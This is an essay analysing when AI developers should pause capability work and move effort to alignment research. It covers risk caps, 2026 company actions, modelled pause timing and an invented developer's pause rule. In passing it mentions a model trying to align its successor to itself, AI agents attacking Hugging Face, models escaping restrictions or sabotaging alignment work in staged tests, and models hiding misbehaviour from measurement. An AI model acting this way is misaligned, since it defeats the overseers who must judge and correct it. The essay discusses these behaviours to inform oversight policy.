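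The group most favors a risk cap, if regulators can carry it out well. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk each company will create over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit such as 1 percent a month. A company could then respond more precisely than by slowing down. For example, if it caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, it could withdraw that model until it had a remedy. The group also suggests that companies may need plans for specific surprises, such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected.

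The group concedes that companies would pressure assessors to find their models safe, and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A cap on near-term risk may also do little for long-term alignment research, so a developer that adopts one would still need to reserve a minimum share of its effort for that research. It would also need to limit total risk, for example with the cumulative hazard budget that Gan mentions.

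### What companies did in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, two things changed his mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement.

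Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that embedded evaluators were the only one of the three steps Anthropic said it would adopt on its own. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators make a rule much easier to check because they can see whether a company follows the practices it claims to, including during training. But somebody still has to decide which finding stops the work, and the three steps, as The Indian Express describes them, don't include one.

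Musk responded that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. OpenAI did this when it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model protects the people who would have used it or suffered from its misuse. But it doesn't in itself shift effort to alignment research, because the company can keep using the model internally and training the next one.

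Other measures did change what staff and computers were working on. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September. Anthropic paused some of its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise), postponed training its next model, and moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is a large number compared with the outside estimate of 373 safety workers at four companies, but the engineers did not go to alignment research. Better security makes it harder for a model to escape or for a thief to break in, but it does not change the model's goals. Similarly, a company that pauses training to repair its safeguards may restart with better containment but without understanding its models any better.

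In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. There is a reasonable case against such pledges. A developer that promises to pause whatever its rivals do may be committing itself to what Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race, stopping even though others will overtake it and take the same risks. But if a company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes, outsiders can't plan around it. A narrower pledge, to pause for as long as the company's lead over its rivals allows, would answer much of the case for removal. So would a notice period of a year before any change took effect.

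Amodei argued in November that the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also defended Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which the company shows that careful practices can succeed and rivals copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do both. He considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. Amodei claims that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. Zvi accepts that it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

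OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should determine the pace of AI. This is sensible for the industry as a whole, but a developer can slow itself down without a law, and the argument would be a poor reason to wait for one before setting its own rule.

### How a shift fails, and how to tell

If a company moves compute to "safety" and its capability scores keep rising at the old rate, some of that compute may be going to capability. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain by building the results of its safety research into its best models, and adjust the share of compute required for safety accordingly.

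A safety test may also have no effect on what a developer does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework under which CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, would test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A shortage of evaluators that delayed a test would therefore have the same effect as a pass. The paper also warns about vague terms. Four years after a 2022 US law required companies to report critical cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. If a developer would do the same thing whether a model passed or failed, researchers may still learn from the test, but it isn't a trigger for shifting effort to alignment research.

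Lateness is easier to quantify. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in Gan's main scenario if compute moves from capability work to safety research and that research works as assumed. The later figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| Start of the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 16 | 63% |
| Month 17 | 81% |

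In the last two months before expert-level AI, a month's hesitation can turn a useful pause into a harmful one.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. Badly designed rules can produce paperwork that crowds out safety work. Development may move underground, to less scrupulous companies or states, or to the military if the pause exempts national security. Talk of a pause may alert governments to the technology's strategic value. An international agreement could lead to secret programmes and accusations of cheating.

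A long pause could cause a recession and more conflict, or prolong the world's exposure to dangers that better AI would have reduced. Enforcing it might require a system of control that pushes politics towards totalitarianism. Campaigning for a pause could turn some supporters violent and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that capability jumps when it ends. A brief pause might also turn into a permanent ban.

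Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these harms, and most of them concern governments and mass campaigns. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to pause, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. The developer still has to worry about pausing too early, empty procedures, rivals who carry on, and a sudden leap in capabilities afterwards. Outsiders can look for signs of each. Reviews that never lead to changes in a model suggest empty procedures, and a growing stock of unused chips or training data suggests a leap to come. If the developer keeps moving the end date without new evidence, it may be balking at resuming.

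### The case for pausing early

People who favour an early pause want its results to protect every later model, and many also doubt that AI systems will help much with alignment before they become a threat. If humans have to do most of the research because nobody can easily check an AI's answers, they need calendar time, and a month of pause is as useful early as it is late.

Supporters of waiting reply that a developer can use up its lead only once, and if it does so now, it may have none left when better models are available to study. Some add that models seem to be improving at research faster than they are becoming misaligned, so there should be a period when their help outweighs the danger they pose. But there are no good measurements of misalignment, and a model that hides its misbehaviour would make the trend look better than it is.

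Gan tests the reply by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of early knowledge is lost. Either change alone barely affects the timing. With both, the best 12-month pause starts at month 9.2 and lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate start and 43.2 for a start at month 13.5. Even under these assumptions, starting nine months too early loses about 3 points, while starting four months too late loses nearly 5, so a developer that is unsure of the best date should lean towards starting early.

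In the same calculations, a developer that has promised to stay under a risk cap can pause too late, because a pause cannot undo an earlier breach. With a cap of 0.15 a month and these assumptions, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the promise within a 12-month lead. Earlier pauses fail because too much of what researchers learn fades before the final models arrive, and later ones fail because the hazard has already passed the cap. With a tighter cap of 0.0492, no start date works.

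Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, accepts many of the objections to restraint. He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. He also accepts that poorly judged restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. But he thinks opponents often avoid the basic problem, which is that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, refusing ever to slow down amounts to a plan to die in those cases. He favours "building the brakes" now, so that people can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. He also disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety research to work on restraint alone.

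He also doubts that rivals are bound to race. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50 percent risk of extinction, and its rival would run 60 percent. If the rival is going to rush, rushing first looks better. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent, and a country that breaks away raises its own risk by 40 points. Each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does. A developer can help by publishing its rule, because rivals can then see what it will do and have less reason to assume the worst.

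### A rule for an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented company, is nine months ahead of its closest rival. It uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for alignment research. The numbers that follow are invented too.

Larkfield's current model will help build the next one. The company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the current model is seriously misaligned. Moving on to the next model carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if it is and a 2 percent risk if it isn't, so the overall risk is 4.8 percent.

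Larkfield also puts its belief that alignment research can work on such models at 40 percent. If the research works, each month of a pause removes a tenth of the risk ahead. Keeping the present model in use adds 0.2 percentage points of risk a month. By the break-even rule for pauses, another month is worthwhile if

0.4 × 0.1 × R > 0.2

where R is the risk of going on, in percentage points. That means any risk above 5 percent, so without more evidence Larkfield should narrowly go on.

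It then arranges a test. Embedded evaluators stage situations in which the model could escape its restrictions or sabotage alignment work without apparent risk of discovery. The test catches 60 percent of misaligned models and wrongly fails 5 percent of sound ones. A pass lowers the chance that the model is misaligned to 4.5 percent and the risk of going on to 3.3 percent. A failure raises them to 57 and 18 percent. The result therefore decides whether Larkfield pauses, and the company can publish its rule:

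- Outside evaluators run the test every month and before each large training run. They keep its contents secret and publish the result within a week.
- If the model fails, Larkfield stops training stronger models within three days and withdraws the failed model from AI research.
- Customers keep their 45 percent of compute. Alignment research rises from 5 to 45 percent, and security and monitoring get the other 10.
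- Training resumes after three passes in a row on newly written tests, or the pause ends after six months and a decision follows.
- Changes to the rule take effect a year after Larkfield announces them.

Three passes are necessary because one good result doesn't cancel a bad one. If Larkfield assumes that retraining the model did nothing to reduce the chance of misalignment, that chance falls from 57 percent to 36 after one pass, 19 after two and 9 after three. The risk of continuing drops below 5 percent only after the third. These figures assume that the tests fail independently and that Larkfield doesn't simply retrain the model until it passes.

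The six-month limit is based on Larkfield's lead over its rival, and leaves three months of that lead in case the rival is closer than Larkfield thinks or speeds up during the pause. Over the full six months, the pause removes an average of 3.4 points of risk and adds 1.2.

If the model is still failing after six months and there has been no measurable improvement, Larkfield should also lower its estimate of the chance that the research works. Suppose research that works has a 90 percent chance of producing a measurable improvement by then. Larkfield's estimate should then fall from 40 percent to about 6 percent. At an 18 percent risk, pausing for more research makes sense only if the estimate is at least 11 percent, so Larkfield should no longer extend the pause for that reason.

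Larkfield then has to choose between continuing at an 18 percent risk and letting its rival overtake it. If the rival would run a 12 percent risk, Larkfield should remain paused and give its safety research away. If the rival would run a 25 percent risk and would stop once Larkfield was ahead, continuing is less dangerous. The outside evaluators should make that estimate, because a company that wants to restart has a strong incentive to judge its rivals reckless.
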